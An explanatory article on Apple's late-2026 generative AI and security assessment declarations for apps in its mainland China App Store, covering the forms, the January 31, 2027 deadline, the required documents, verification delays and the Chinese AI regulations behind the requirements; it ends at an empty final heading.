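# Apple's generative AI compliance declarations for the App Store in mainland China

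## What did Apple add for AI apps in mainland China?

For its mainland China App Store, Apple now asks every developer whether their app generates content with AI. Developers answer on the App Compliance page of App Store Connect, the website where they submit apps to Apple. The page has two forms. In the AI content declaration, titled "AI-Generated or Synthetic Content", developers state whether the app gives users in mainland China services such as chatbots, image or video generation, or voice and face alteration. In the security assessment declaration, they state whether the app has features there for which Chinese rules require a formal review of risks and safeguards. These features include the distribution of AI-generated content and end-to-end encrypted messaging, which only the sender and recipient can read.

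Apple's help page for developers, *View China mainland compliance information*, explains the generative AI declarations. A developer who answers yes in the declarations has to upload proof. An app already in the mainland store needs completed and verified declarations by January 31, 2027, to stay there. A newly approved app stays out of the mainland store until Apple has verified its declarations, but it goes on sale in every other country the developer has selected.

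Apple says existing apps must meet the January deadline "to remain available on the App Store", without specifying which store. It almost certainly means the mainland China store, because the sentence concerns apps in mainland China and Apple confines the penalty to the mainland everywhere else on the page. If so, a German developer with a few customers in mainland China would lose only those customers by ignoring the forms.

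### How the change became known

Apple seems to have made no public announcement. The news spread through reports such as TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026), a November 17 brief that relays a report published the same day by IT Home, a Chinese technology news site. TechNode cites no notice from Apple. Apple's help page is undated, so it is unknown when Apple posted the text.

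There are two places where one would expect to find a notice. One is Apple's news feed for developers, where the items up to early November, the latest of them Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, include nothing on the China forms. The other is Apple's *Upcoming Requirements*, a running list of deadlines, which has no entry for the forms or for January 31, 2027. I would be wrong to lean hard on either absence

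The news items stop about two weeks before IT Home's report, so they would not include a later notice. The list of deadlines also omits a worldwide change to age ratings that Apple did announce. Still, Apple has used that list for a regional legal duty before, when it warned developers that apps without "trader status", a disclosure under EU law, would be removed from the EU store from February 17, 2025. Apple may have emailed the developers concerned about the China forms, but no such email has been found.

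Apple's new age-rating questions are unrelated to the China AI forms, although both made news in November and both are due in January. Levytam (2026), in *Apple to Require 18+ Ratings for Dating Apps and Romantic Virtual Companions*, reported on November 3 that all developers must answer the age-rating questions by January 12, 2027. Developers must state whether their app lets people share their real-world location, and whether it offers dating or a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content. Apps that offer dating or such a companion will be rated at least 18+. The questions apply worldwide, so the developer of a companion chatbot in the mainland store would have to complete both sets.

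Apple requires developers to complete the China declarations for every app in the mainland store. If an app lacks the regulated features, or if the developer has disabled or geoblocked them in mainland China, the developer must still select No. TechNode reported that existing apps "covered by the requirements" have until January 31 to act, which suggests that developers of apps without AI don't need to respond. The misreading is easy to make because Apple ties the declarations to apps that offer the regulated features in one sentence, and states the requirement for all apps in a note further down.

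The deadline differs too. TechNode reports that developers have until January 31 to submit their information, but Apple wants the declarations "completed and verified" by then, so a developer who submits everything on January 30 could well miss Apple's deadline. The deadline is 75 days after IT Home's report. In that time, Apple has to check the declarations, and developers who don't yet hold the right papers may also need to deal with Chinese regulators.

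Apple gives encrypted instant messaging as one of its two examples of features that need a security assessment. TechNode's brief, which has a headline about generative AI, mentions such features without naming any, so the developer of a private messaging app with no AI features could wrongly conclude that it doesn't apply to them.

### The mainland store and its regulators

Apple's license agreement for developers defines App Store Connect as the company's proprietary online tool for managing the content of applications. Developers upload each version of an app there, then submit it to App Review, where reviewers check it against published guidelines before release. Apple reported in 2026 that it had kept more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers the previous year.

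One of the guidelines requires apps to comply with the law everywhere developers offer them, and makes developers responsible for finding out what that law is. Apple's *Communication Message*, a letter that one developer made public, shows how this works in China. Apple wrote that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates China's telecom and internet industry, had found that the app broke rules on personal information. If the developer did not fix the problem by April 20, 2026, the ministry would demand that Apple remove the app from the China store. With the new forms, Apple now asks for the evidence itself, before any ministry has complained about a particular app.

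Such demands can apply to a single store because Apple can set different terms in each one. The mainland store does not include Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan. In Taiwan's store, for example, Apple lowered its standard commission from 30% to 26% on October 31, 2026, after discussions with the local competition authority. It announced the change only for that store.

Apple had other requirements specific to the mainland store before it added the AI forms. Since 2023, developers have needed an internet content provider (ICP) filing, a registration with the Chinese authorities, to put a new app on sale there (MacRumors, *Apple Adopts Tighter Chinese App Store Rules, Closing Foreign App Loophole*, 2023). Apple also displays the Chinese name and official identification number of mainland organizations on their apps' product pages, a requirement it explained in *View Mainland China compliance information*,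 an earlier version of the help page that now covers the AI forms. Under a tax decree described in Apple's *Manage information for State Council Decree No. 810*, it reports developers who reside in mainland China to the State Taxation Administration. These older requirements mostly concern who the developer is, while the AI forms cover what the app does, which is harder for Apple to establish from a company register.

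The new forms relate to requirements from two authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and generative AI, and its local offices handle much of the contact with companies. The Ministry of Public Security is the national police ministry, and its work includes the security of online services. The public security authorities run the National Internet Security Management Service Platform, the website where companies submit security assessments. Other app stores also deal with both authorities. Huawei's guidance for developers of generative AI apps cites a joint move by the CAC and the ministry to tighten security assessments of voice-based social apps and deepfake technology. Apple does not give legal advice on whether an app falls under the rules, and refers developers with questions to the CAC's guidance or to the platform.

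The headline figures for the mainland App Store are an uncertain guide to how much business runs through it. *Chinese developers boost Apple App Store* (Ma Si, China Daily, 2026) reports on a study by the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics and the research company Analysis Group. The researchers put total billings and sales at 4 trillion yuan (about $597 billion) in 2025, up from nearly 2 trillion in 2020. About 3.7 trillion yuan of the 2025 total came from physical goods and services bought through apps, on which Apple takes no commission. In-app advertising brought in 212 billion yuan. Digital goods and services, which would presumably include chatbot subscriptions, came to 149 billion yuan, less than 4% of the total.

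It is also unclear whose sales these are. Ma credits the total to developers in China, who earn more than half of their revenue from users abroad, but then appears to attribute the same total to the "China App Store ecosystem" when breaking it down. The study's sponsor is unclear too. Apple supported earlier studies of the App Store by Analysis Group, and Ma quotes Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, praising Chinese developers, so some caution about the framing seems wise. The visitor figure is easier to interpret. An average of nearly 167 million people visited the store each week in 2025. Developers have to answer Apple's questions for every app in the store, so the forms also apply to the shopping and delivery apps behind most of the 3.7 trillion yuan, whether or not AI contributes to their sales.

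### Filing, assessment and label

Chinese rules put three separate demands on AI services, and Apple's forms touch each of them differently.

A filing is a record of a service or algorithm that a regulator has accepted. Companies must complete one before they offer a generative AI service to the public, according to *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案 国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026), an article from the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网). The article reports that Apple completed a filing in July 2026 for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, on the iPhone. The filing is in the name of a subsidiary, Apple Technology Development (Shanghai). Apple had to add to the filing to cover tablets and laptops. The CAC's Shanghai office announced on November 9 that this addition was complete, in a notice that appears in *“Apple智能”生成式人工智能服务新增苹果平板和苹果笔记本电脑两类场景* (2026), from the newspaper Beijing Daily (北京日报).

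Each filing is for a named service from a named company, and it can even specify the kind of device. Because filings are this specific, Apple can screen apps by checking filing numbers against the regulator's records, without judging how safe the model is. For the AI content declaration, Apple accepts either a generative AI filing, which it calls a Large Language Model (LLM) filing, or an algorithm filing.

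A security assessment examines the risks of an online service and the safeguards against them. It produces a report and, if successful, a "passed" status on the public security platform. Apple asks for evidence of both. Features that have little to do with AI can also require an assessment, so the same form covers both encrypted messaging and synthetic video. An app can therefore need an assessment without needing a filing for a model.

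China's Labeling Measures, in force since September 2025, set rules for marking AI-generated or synthetic content. The developer guide *audit key points*, from another app platform, cites them as requiring AI apps to add both "explicit and implicit identifiers", meaning a mark that people can notice and one embedded in the file's data. The guide lists an algorithm filing and a security assessment as separate requirements, so a developer who has completed all the paperwork would still break the labeling rules by releasing unmarked AI-generated pictures. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* records action by the CAC against apps in November 2025 over missing labels.

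The law Apple cites for its AI content declaration is the Labeling Measures, but as proof it asks for a filing number and, if someone else owns the technology, an authorization document from the owner. Its instructions don't ask developers to show that their apps label anything.

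## What must a developer declare, and what happens if a check fails?

Developers must complete both forms separately for each app in the mainland store, even if the app doesn't use AI. They open the app in App Store Connect, click App Compliance under General in the sidebar, and select Edit next to the form they want. For the older display of a mainland organization's name and identification number, a developer confirms the details once for the whole account.

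Only the Account Holder, who is the main person on a developer account, and users with the Admin role can file the declarations. Someone with the narrower App Manager role can withdraw an old version of an app, according to Apple's *Make a version unavailable for download*, but cannot file either form.

Each form starts with a yes-or-no question about whether the app offers the regulated features to users in mainland China. Apple asks for documents only if the developer answers Yes. A developer whose app has these features can still answer No if they are disabled there or geoblocked, meaning blocked based on the user's location. For example, the developer of a photo app with an AI image generator can truthfully answer No if users in mainland China can't reach the generator.

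### Proof of a filing, and of permission to use it

A developer who answers Yes in the AI content declaration enters the number of an approved filing and its registered name, which may differ from the brand that customers see. The regulator issues the number, so a developer who doesn't have one yet can't complete the form.

Many apps run on another company's model. Apple supplies no template for the authorization document that their developers need, but it wants the document to show three things:

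- the registered name and filing number of the model or algorithm
- the name of the developer, as the party with permission to use it
- the name of the owner giving permission, which must match the owner in the CAC's registry

Apple's wording of this list is confusing because it uses "provider" in two senses. Where Apple says that formats vary "by provider", the word means the company that supplies the technology, but later it means the developer who receives permission.

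The requirement to name the developer could cause trouble for small companies that signed up for a model online. Standard terms of service usually don't name the customer, so they would probably fail the check, and the developer would need to ask the model's owner for a letter.

The registry requirement is even stricter, because the permission must come from the entity named in the filing. Apple Intelligence, for example, is filed under Apple's Shanghai subsidiary, so a letter of permission from the parent company in California would name the wrong entity. A developer who buys access to a model through a reseller has a similar problem, because the reseller can confirm the purchase but isn't the owner on record.

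Apple's list doesn't require the authorization document to name the app, so one document could cover several apps by the same developer, although the model's owner might want to limit it to one.

### Proof of a security assessment

A developer who answers Yes in the security assessment declaration must upload two documents. The first is a screenshot from the public security platform showing the app's name, the provider's name and a status of "pass" or "passed review". The second is a copy of the assessment report with the same two names and the company's official seal, or chop, which Chinese companies use much as others use a signature. Because both documents must name the app, a developer can't reuse them for another app.

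The seal may be awkward for individual developers. Apple accepts an authorization document that names an individual developer, but it mentions no alternative to a company seal on the assessment report. It doesn't explain what a developer without a company, or a foreign company without a Chinese seal, should upload.

Apple also tells developers to redact confidential and proprietary information from their documents. This makes sense for a contract that lists prices or a report that describes an app's safeguards. The names, filing number, status and seal obviously have to stay legible. Apple gives no further guidance on how much a developer may redact, and heavy redaction could conceivably lead it to reject a document.

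### When Apple rejects a declaration

After the developer saves a form, App Store Connect shows one of four statuses.

| Status | What it means |
|---|---|
| Missing Info | The developer answered Yes but has not supplied all the details or documents. |
| Pending Verification | The developer has supplied everything, and Apple is checking it. |
| Verification Failed | Apple did not accept the information or documents. |
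| Active | Apple accepted them, and the app is eligible for the mainland store. |

These descriptions fit a developer who answered Yes. Apple doesn't explain which status follows a No, which comes with no documents to check. But it says the status changes to Pending Verification when the developer saves the answer, and makes no exception for a No, so a No probably goes through some kind of check too.

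Verification is separate from App Review, so an app can pass one and fail the other. For example, if reviewers approve a new version of a chatbot app but its filing number contains a typo, the app could remain on sale in 174 of the App Store's 175 countries and regions, all except mainland China.

A developer can quickly correct the number on the App Compliance page, but Apple won't review the correction until the developer submits a new version of the app to App Review. This is required even though nothing is wrong with the old version.

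That is a small nuisance for an app in active development, but it could be real work for one that nobody has updated in years. Since April 2026, Apple has required developers to build uploads with version 26 or later of Xcode, its programming software, and since September to target iOS 13 or later. An old app may therefore need code changes before its developer can submit a corrected filing number. Developers who submit an update must also answer the new age-rating questions about dating and location sharing, according to Apple's *Latest News*, even if they only want to correct a China form.

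Apple is less clear about apps that are already in the mainland store. It says that an app that fails a check "will remain unavailable" there, which makes sense only if the app wasn't already available. If an existing app fails in December, Apple might remove it immediately, hold back only the new version, or do nothing until the January 31 deadline. The last two seem more likely, since immediate removal would penalize developers for submitting early. But Apple doesn't rule it out, so developers have good reason to check every name and number before submitting.

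### How much time is there?

The deadline is January 31, 2027, which was 75 days away when TechNode published its report on November 17 and 56 days away on December 6. It falls on a Sunday, so the last ordinary working day before it is Friday, January 29.

Apple doesn't say how long verification takes. The best available guide is its app review time, although checking Chinese regulatory documents could well take longer. Apple's *App Review* help page states that, on average, Apple reviews 90% of submissions in less than 24 hours. Its confirmation email, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *App Stuck Waiting Review (routine update)* (2026), gives a slower estimate of half of apps within 24 hours and more than 90% within 48.

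Some developers wait much longer. The developer who quoted the email had submitted a routine update on July 24, 2026, and was still waiting six days later. Apple's *App Review* forum was full of similar complaints in early December. One developer reported an average wait of 15 days over three months. Another had an urgent fix in the queue for nine days, even though Apple had agreed to speed it up. Developers whose apps pass in a few hours have little reason to post, so these complaints show that two-week waits happen but not how often. As of December 5, none of the latest posts asked about the China forms, and Apple had offered no guidance on them in the forum.

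A failed first attempt causes further delay because the developer has to queue again. In the thread *App Review Delay*, one participant warned that a resubmitted app goes to the end of the queue. Apple's support staff told another developer much the same thing in November.

Consider a hypothetical developer whose chatbot app is already in the mainland store and runs on another company's model. On Monday, January 25, the developer learns that verification has failed, because the authorization letter came from a reseller. The model's owner provides a new letter in three days. On Thursday, January 28, the developer uploads the letter and submits a new version of the app. What happens next depends on Apple's speed:

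| Time Apple takes to check the version and the declaration | Date it finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Saturday, January 30 | One day to spare |
| 6 days | Wednesday, February 3 | Three days late |
| 15 days | Friday, February 12 | Twelve days late |

If the model's owner needed a week to write the letter, the developer would miss the deadline before Apple had anything to check.

In the two slower cases, the developer has done everything possible by January 28, but the form shows Pending Verification on the day of the deadline, which is not enough under Apple's wording. Apple might be lenient with apps waiting in its queue, but it hasn't promised to be.

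A developer should make the first submission by about December 25, roughly halfway through the 75 days. That leaves 37 days: 15 for a first check that fails, a week to get a better document, and 15 for the second check. If each check takes only two days, the developer could submit as late as January 20. Both dates assume that the developer already has a filing number and a finished security assessment, where the app needs them.

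Apple doesn't say what prompts it to review an existing app's first declaration, though it says it reviews a corrected one with the next app version. It may check the form as soon as the developer saves it, or it may wait for an update. If it waits, a developer who saves the form in December and has no update planned could still be unverified on January 31. Submitting a small update along with the form looks safer, despite the slight risk that a failed check would affect the app's place in the store early.

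### A heavier penalty than the age-rating deadline

Apple had another deadline exactly a year earlier, on January 31, 2026, for developers to answer updated questions about age ratings. The penalty for missing it was much lighter. In its final reminder, quoted by a developer in the forum thread *Apple’s age rating deadline*, Apple warned that developers who didn't answer would be unable to submit app updates. Their apps stayed on sale. Apple had already converted existing ratings to its new system automatically, so a developer with no update planned might not have noticed the penalty.

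The penalty under the China declarations applies to the app itself, so an app can be removed from the mainland store even if it hasn't changed in two years and never will. The age-rating questions only needed answers, but a developer who answers Yes on the China forms also needs documents from a regulator and perhaps from another company.

The developer in the thread also asked whether a late answer would be enough to allow updates again or the app would stay locked after the deadline. The thread contains no reply from Apple. On its list of requirements, Apple called the penalty an "interruption", which suggests that a late answer would be enough. This also matters for the mainland store, because a developer who never answered the age-rating questions can't submit an update, and without an update Apple won't review a corrected China declaration.

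The EU's rule on trader status is a closer precedent, because there too Apple removed apps from a regional store until it had verified the developer's information. But Apple first blocked developers without trader status from submitting updates for apps in the EU store, starting October 16, 2024, and removed the apps from that store four months later. Apple has not described a similar intermediate step for existing apps in mainland China, so a developer who missed the news in November might first learn of the forms when the app is removed.

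In the EU, an approved app can also stay unavailable while Apple checks the developer's trader status. In early December 2026, a developer in Poland wrote in Apple's forum that an app had passed App Review and was available in 148 countries, but not in any of the 27 EU countries. Apple had been reviewing the developer's trader status since November 26. Another developer had made an app only for customers in Germany. Apple approved two versions within four days, but nobody could download either because the trader check was still unfinished after more than a week. App Review approval evidently doesn't speed up a separate compliance check, though Apple may process the China forms faster or slower because it checks different information for the EU.

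Apple's penalty is reversible in both regions. Once Apple verifies a corrected China declaration and approves the new version, the app becomes available in the mainland store. Apple doesn't mention a fine, a limit on attempts or any effect on the developer's other apps.

### What happens to people who already have the app?

Customers with accounts in the mainland store would lose access, wherever they are. A customer's store depends on the country or region set in their Apple Account, according to Apple's *Manage availability for your app on the App Store*. A student from Chengdu who lives in Paris but has kept a mainland account could no longer get the app, while an American visiting Chengdu with a US account still could.

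Apple doesn't say what happens to copies already installed. They would probably keep working, since removing an app from a store doesn't in itself delete it from anyone's phone. But users could presumably no longer get updates, including security fixes, through the mainland store. An AI app that depends on the developer's servers would also stop working if the developer stopped serving those customers.

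It is harder to guess whether people could download the app again after deleting it or buying a new phone. A developer in the forum thread *Difference between "Remove from Sale" and deleting an app regarding re-downloads* believed that after an app is deleted from App Store Connect, people can keep using installed copies but can't download it again. The developer was unsure whether the same is true when Apple removes an app or when a developer takes it off sale. Apple's instructions for the China forms don't settle this or specify which of these actions a missed deadline would most resemble. The difference matters a lot for a paid app, because customers could lose something they had bought.

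### How would Apple check a No?

Apple's instructions explain in detail how to prove a Yes answer, but not how to prove a No. Some wrong answers would be easy to catch, such as a No for an app called an AI chatbot. Geoblocking is harder to check, because a reviewer in California could see an image generator without knowing whether users in Shanghai can reach it. Apple would have to test the app as a user in mainland China would, or take the developer's word for it.

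Deliberately answering No when the truth is Yes could bring much harsher consequences than failing a check. In October 2026, Apple added guideline 2.5.19 to its rules for apps, which restates an older ban on misrepresenting an app during App Review and changing it after approval. The penalties include removal of the app and expulsion from the Apple Developer Program, which developers must belong to in order to publish in the App Store. Apple added the guideline with tools for making fake nude images in mind. The IT Home (IT之家) article *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026) describes how such apps pass review first and unlock the harmful feature later.

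Apple hasn't connected this guideline to the China forms, but it would seem to cover a developer who answers No while the app's chatbot is switched off, then switches it on for mainland users after approval. The guideline fits less well if a developer misreads the question and selects No but leaves the chatbot in plain view. That developer has hidden nothing from the reviewers, so a status of Verification Failed seems the more likely result.

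A developer who answers Yes without the required documents can't offer the app on the mainland China store until they provide them. A developer who deliberately conceals a generative AI feature risks expulsion from the App Store in every country. Apple says it closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse in 2025.

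## Which Chinese rules require an app store to check AI apps?

Three sets of Chinese rules require app stores to check AI apps: the deep synthesis provisions of 2023, the Labeling Measures of 2025, and rules on companion chatbots that took effect in July 2026. The Interim Measures of August 2023, the best-known Chinese rules on generative AI, don't mention app stores, but they set duties for developers that a store can check.

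Apple's help page links to the Labeling Measures and, for the security assessment declaration, to the Interim Measures. Apple doesn't name the deep synthesis provisions, although they explain its requests for documents better than the other two do.

### Article 13 of the deep synthesis provisions

The oldest of these rules are the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, which the CAC and two ministries issued on November 25, 2022. They took effect on January 10, 2023. Article 23 defines deep synthesis broadly. It includes question-and-answer dialogue, text-to-speech, music generation and image restoration as well as face swapping. A chatbot is therefore a deep synthesis service, and an app that uses AI to repair old photos probably is too.

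Article 13 requires app stores to review apps before listing them, manage them routinely afterwards and respond to emergencies. For deep synthesis apps, stores must also check matters such as the security assessment and the filing. If an app breaks the rules, the store must promptly refuse to list it, issue a warning, suspend the service or remove the app.

The article doesn't specify how to check, so a store could ask the developer for a number, look the service up in the regulator's registry, or do both. The article also doesn't specify which of the four measures applies to which offense, so a store could presumably warn a developer whose filing is out of date and remove an app that never had one.

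Other articles set out what the developer should have ready. Article 19 requires companies to file if their services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which roughly means that people could use them to spread views or organize. The provisions don't define the phrase further. Article 20 requires a security assessment when a company launches a new product or function with the same characteristics. Article 15 requires an assessment of tools that generate or edit faces and voices, or scenes that might affect national security. The company can do this assessment itself or hire a professional body.

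Companies that supply the technology behind an app must also file. The English translation of Article 19 is muddled on this point, but the Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), has a separate paragraph requiring these "technical supporters" to follow the same procedure as companies that serve the public. A model's owner can therefore have a filing even if it runs no consumer app, which helps explain why Apple accepts another company's filing number.

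Everyone with a filing must also display the filing number prominently on their website or app, with a link to the public record. This makes it easier for a store to check an app, but also makes the numbers easy to copy.

On July 31, 2023, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), an analysis from the law firm Han Kun. The store's notice told developers to comply with the deep synthesis provisions. The Interim Measures were still two weeks from taking effect, so the store evidently treated the older rules as enough reason to remove the apps.

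### What the Interim Measures add

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023), which took effect on August 15, 2023. The measures apply to services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. A company that develops or uses the technology without offering it to the public there is exempt.

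Under Article 22, a company is a provider even if it offers generative AI only through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software use its model. So the owner of a model and the developer of a chatbot built on it can both be providers, each with duties under the measures.

The main duty for Apple's purposes is in Article 17, which requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The deep synthesis provisions use the same phrase. Article 17 refers to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021) for the filing procedure. Those rules are for recommendation algorithms, but they define recommendation technology broadly enough to include algorithms that generate content.

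No article gives app stores a duty, but Article 20 comes closest. When a service from outside mainland China breaks the rules, the CAC must notify "relevant institutions" (有关机构) to take technical or other measures against it. An app store could well be one of these institutions, since removing an app is an obvious way to cut off such a service. But the article applies only after the CAC has found a problem, whereas Apple now asks for documents in advance.

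### A visible label and a hidden one

Article 12 of the Interim Measures requires providers to label generated images and videos, but leaves the details to the deep synthesis provisions. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) are more specific. Four agencies announced them on March 14, 2025, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The measures took effect on September 1, 2025, along with a mandatory technical standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025). The standard has one chapter on visible labels and another on hidden ones, with examples in the appendices.

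Suppose someone asks an app for a picture of a panda on a skateboard. The visible label could be the words "AI-generated" in a corner of the picture. The hidden label is an entry in the file's metadata, information stored alongside the image that software can read but a viewer wouldn't notice. It records that the picture is synthetic, along with the name or code of the company that provided the service and a reference number for the picture.

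When the user posts the panda picture on a social network, Article 6 requires the network to check the metadata for the hidden label and, if it finds one, tell viewers that the picture is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the user says the picture came from AI, the network must tell viewers that it might be AI-generated. If the network has neither a label nor a statement from the user but detects signs of AI generation, it must call the picture suspected AI content.

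Visible labels are required for services that could confuse or mislead the public, such as chatbots, imitated voices and face swaps. Article 9 makes an exception when a user asks for a copy without a visible label. The company may supply it after making the user's own labeling duties clear in the service agreement, and must then keep a record for at least six months.

### What the Labeling Measures ask of a store

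Article 7 requires app stores reviewing an app to ask the developer whether the app provides AI generation services. If it does, they must check materials related to its labels.

Apple's yes-or-no question almost certainly comes from this article. Apple's awkward phrase, "AI-generation or Synthetic services", follows the Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法*. The Chinese is closer to "AI generation and synthesis services" than to the English translation's "generative AI services". Even the developer of a calculator has to answer, because the article requires stores to ask developers generally.

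The measures don't name any companies, but the German technology site heise online reported in *AI content must be labeled in China from September* that they would place obligations on app store operators "such as Apple and Google".

Article 7 doesn't define the labeling materials. They might be screenshots of the visible label, a sample file containing the hidden label, or the service agreement, where the developer must describe how the labels work (Article 8). Apple doesn't ask for any of these in its instructions.

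### Which rule explains which document?

Apple doesn't say which article each of its requests is based on. The matches in this table are interpretations of the texts, and Apple or the CAC might explain the requests differently.

| What Apple asks for | Provision that fits best | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or no on AI generation | Labeling Measures, Article 7 | Very closely |
| Filing number and registered name | Deep synthesis provisions, Article 13 | Closely: stores must check filings |
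| Authorization document from the technology's owner | Deep synthesis provisions, Article 13 | Loosely: the article doesn't mention permission |
| Proof and report of a security assessment for AI features | Deep synthesis provisions, Article 13 | Closely: stores must check assessments |
| Verified declarations for apps already on sale | Deep synthesis provisions, Article 13 | Fairly closely: stores must also manage apps routinely |
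| No labeling materials | Labeling Measures, Article 7 | Poorly: stores must check them |

None of these articles explains why Apple's security assessment declaration also covers encrypted messaging, which comes from older provisions issued in 2018.

The authorization document is the hardest to trace to a specific rule. Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers to use foundation models from lawful sources, and a letter from the model's owner would be good evidence of that. But the requirement applies to companies that process training data, and many app developers only send requests to a finished model. A more practical explanation is that any developer could copy a well-known model's public filing number into Apple's form, so Apple needs something that connects the number to the developer.

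Apple's form also seems stricter than the law in one respect. The deep synthesis provisions and the Interim Measures both require a filing only from services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Apple requires a filing number from every developer who answers Yes. The developer of an app that removes the background from product photos might reasonably believe that the app needs no filing, but the form has no option for that. Apple may have decided that the legal test is too vague for its staff to apply app by app.

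Apple does not ask for the labeling materials, though the law seems to require it to. Article 12 of the Labeling Measures might explain why. It requires companies to give the authorities these materials when they complete an algorithm filing or a security assessment, so Apple could be relying on the authorities to have already checked them.

Relying on the filing would be a weak substitute for checking the app. Article 12 didn't apply to filings completed before September 2025. And if an app runs on another company's model, the model owner's filing may well describe the owner's own chatbot, while the labels users see depend on the app's developer. Apple's reviewers could look for labels when they test an app, but the help page for the China forms doesn't mention this.

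### How well do apps label AI content?

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how many apps in mainland China label their output correctly. Guides such as *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describe how and when major platforms label AI content. Calculating a compliance rate would require a sample of content known to come from AI and a count of how much of it is labelled correctly.

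According to the CAC's account in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products by July 6, 2026, in the first phase of a national campaign. The figure combines websites, apps and AI agents, and the campaign's targets included missing filings, weak safety filters and manipulated training data as well as poor labeling. The CAC doesn't say how many of the products lacked labels or how many it examined, so the figure could reflect widespread noncompliance or just a thorough search.

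Some companies were still breaking the rules months after they took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* (2026) records that on February 12, 2026, the CAC concluded several investigations into platforms that had spread AI content without the mandatory labels.

An unlabeled picture found online is weak evidence that the app that made it failed to label it, because the user may have asked for an unlabeled copy under Article 9 or removed the label, which Article 10 forbids if done maliciously. Testing the apps themselves would be more informative. A researcher could generate 50 pictures in each of 100 popular apps, download them, and check both the image and the metadata for labels. Apple could run the same check on a single picture during App Review.

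### What changed in 2026?

The companion rules are the only new rules from 2026 known to give app stores a specific duty to check AI apps. Five agencies published them on April 10, and they took effect on July 15. They apply to services, such as virtual partners, that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the rules exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools, among others.

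A provider must complete a security assessment before launching a companion service, and another when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check the assessments and filings of companion apps, and can refuse, warn, suspend or remove an app that breaks the rules. Latham & Watkins' summary of the app store rule is worded almost the same as Article 13 of the deep synthesis provisions.

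But Apple's forms don't seem to cover this assessment. Companion providers submit their reports to the provincial office of the CAC, while Apple asks for a screenshot from the public security platform. A developer could therefore satisfy Apple's form without doing the companion assessment. Apple may check for the assessment another way, or it may not have updated its forms for the new rules yet. The lawyers think the rules are unlikely to apply to providers outside China, so foreign developers may be less affected.

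The campaign began on April 30. According to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026), the campaign's first phase covered failures to complete model filings and weak labeling of AI content. The CAC clearly expected app stores to help, though they weren't the main target. In July, the CAC reported that Huawei had added a special review of generative AI filings and labels to its app store. Huawei's review covers both things Chinese rules require stores to check, while Apple's new forms cover only the filings.

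*中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), carried by Xinhua on September 2, gives the CAC's account of the second phase of its AI app campaign. The CAC said the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo had set strict rules for developers and for listing apps, and were rechecking a sample of the apps already available. By then, authorities had acted against more than 2,400 websites and apps in that phase.

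Apple appears in neither account. Both were lists of companies the CAC was praising, so Apple's absence doesn't show that the CAC was unhappy with it. Still, by September the stores of four Chinese phone makers had publicly tightened their checks, and there were no reports yet that Apple had done the same.

The other big change is the amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The AI rules rely on this and other general laws, particularly for penalties. It isn't clear whether the amendments changed what a store risks by listing an AI app without a filing.

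### Penalties for developers and stores

The AI rules say much more about punishing developers than about punishing stores.

| Rules | Developer | App store |
|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis provisions | Penalties under other laws, heavier if the consequences are serious | No penalty named |
| Interim Measures | Penalties under other laws; where those have none, a warning, public criticism and an order to fix the problem, then suspension of the service | Not mentioned |
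| Labeling Measures | Action under other laws | Action under other laws |
| Companion rules | Warnings and orders to fix the problem, then closure of the service and fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) | No separate fine in Latham & Watkins' summary |

The highest fines under the companion rules, 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, are for violations that endanger people's lives or health and cause harm. Fines for other serious violations, or for refusing to fix a problem, are 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. A developer who earns a living from the mainland store would probably lose more from having an app removed than from either fine.

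Even before any formal penalty, the authorities can require a service with serious security risks to stop registering new users until it has dealt with the risks, under Article 21 of the deep synthesis provisions. They also enforce the assessment duty. One of ten cases that the CAC published on September 16, 2025, concerned the security assessment for deep synthesis, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* (2025).

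The penalties for stores are less clear. Article 13 of the deep synthesis provisions requires them to check apps, but Article 22, on penalties, names only service providers and technical supporters. The Labeling Measures refer to anyone who breaks them, which must include a store that skips its checks, but they leave the consequences to other laws. So a store that lists an unfiled chatbot is breaking a rule, but the AI rules don't say how much it would have to pay.

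Neglecting the duty could still hurt Apple. The authorities may be able to act under the Cybersecurity Law or other general laws, and Apple's large business in mainland China depends on their goodwill. Apple also needed to get its own AI service through the filing system in 2026.

### Why did Apple act in November 2026?

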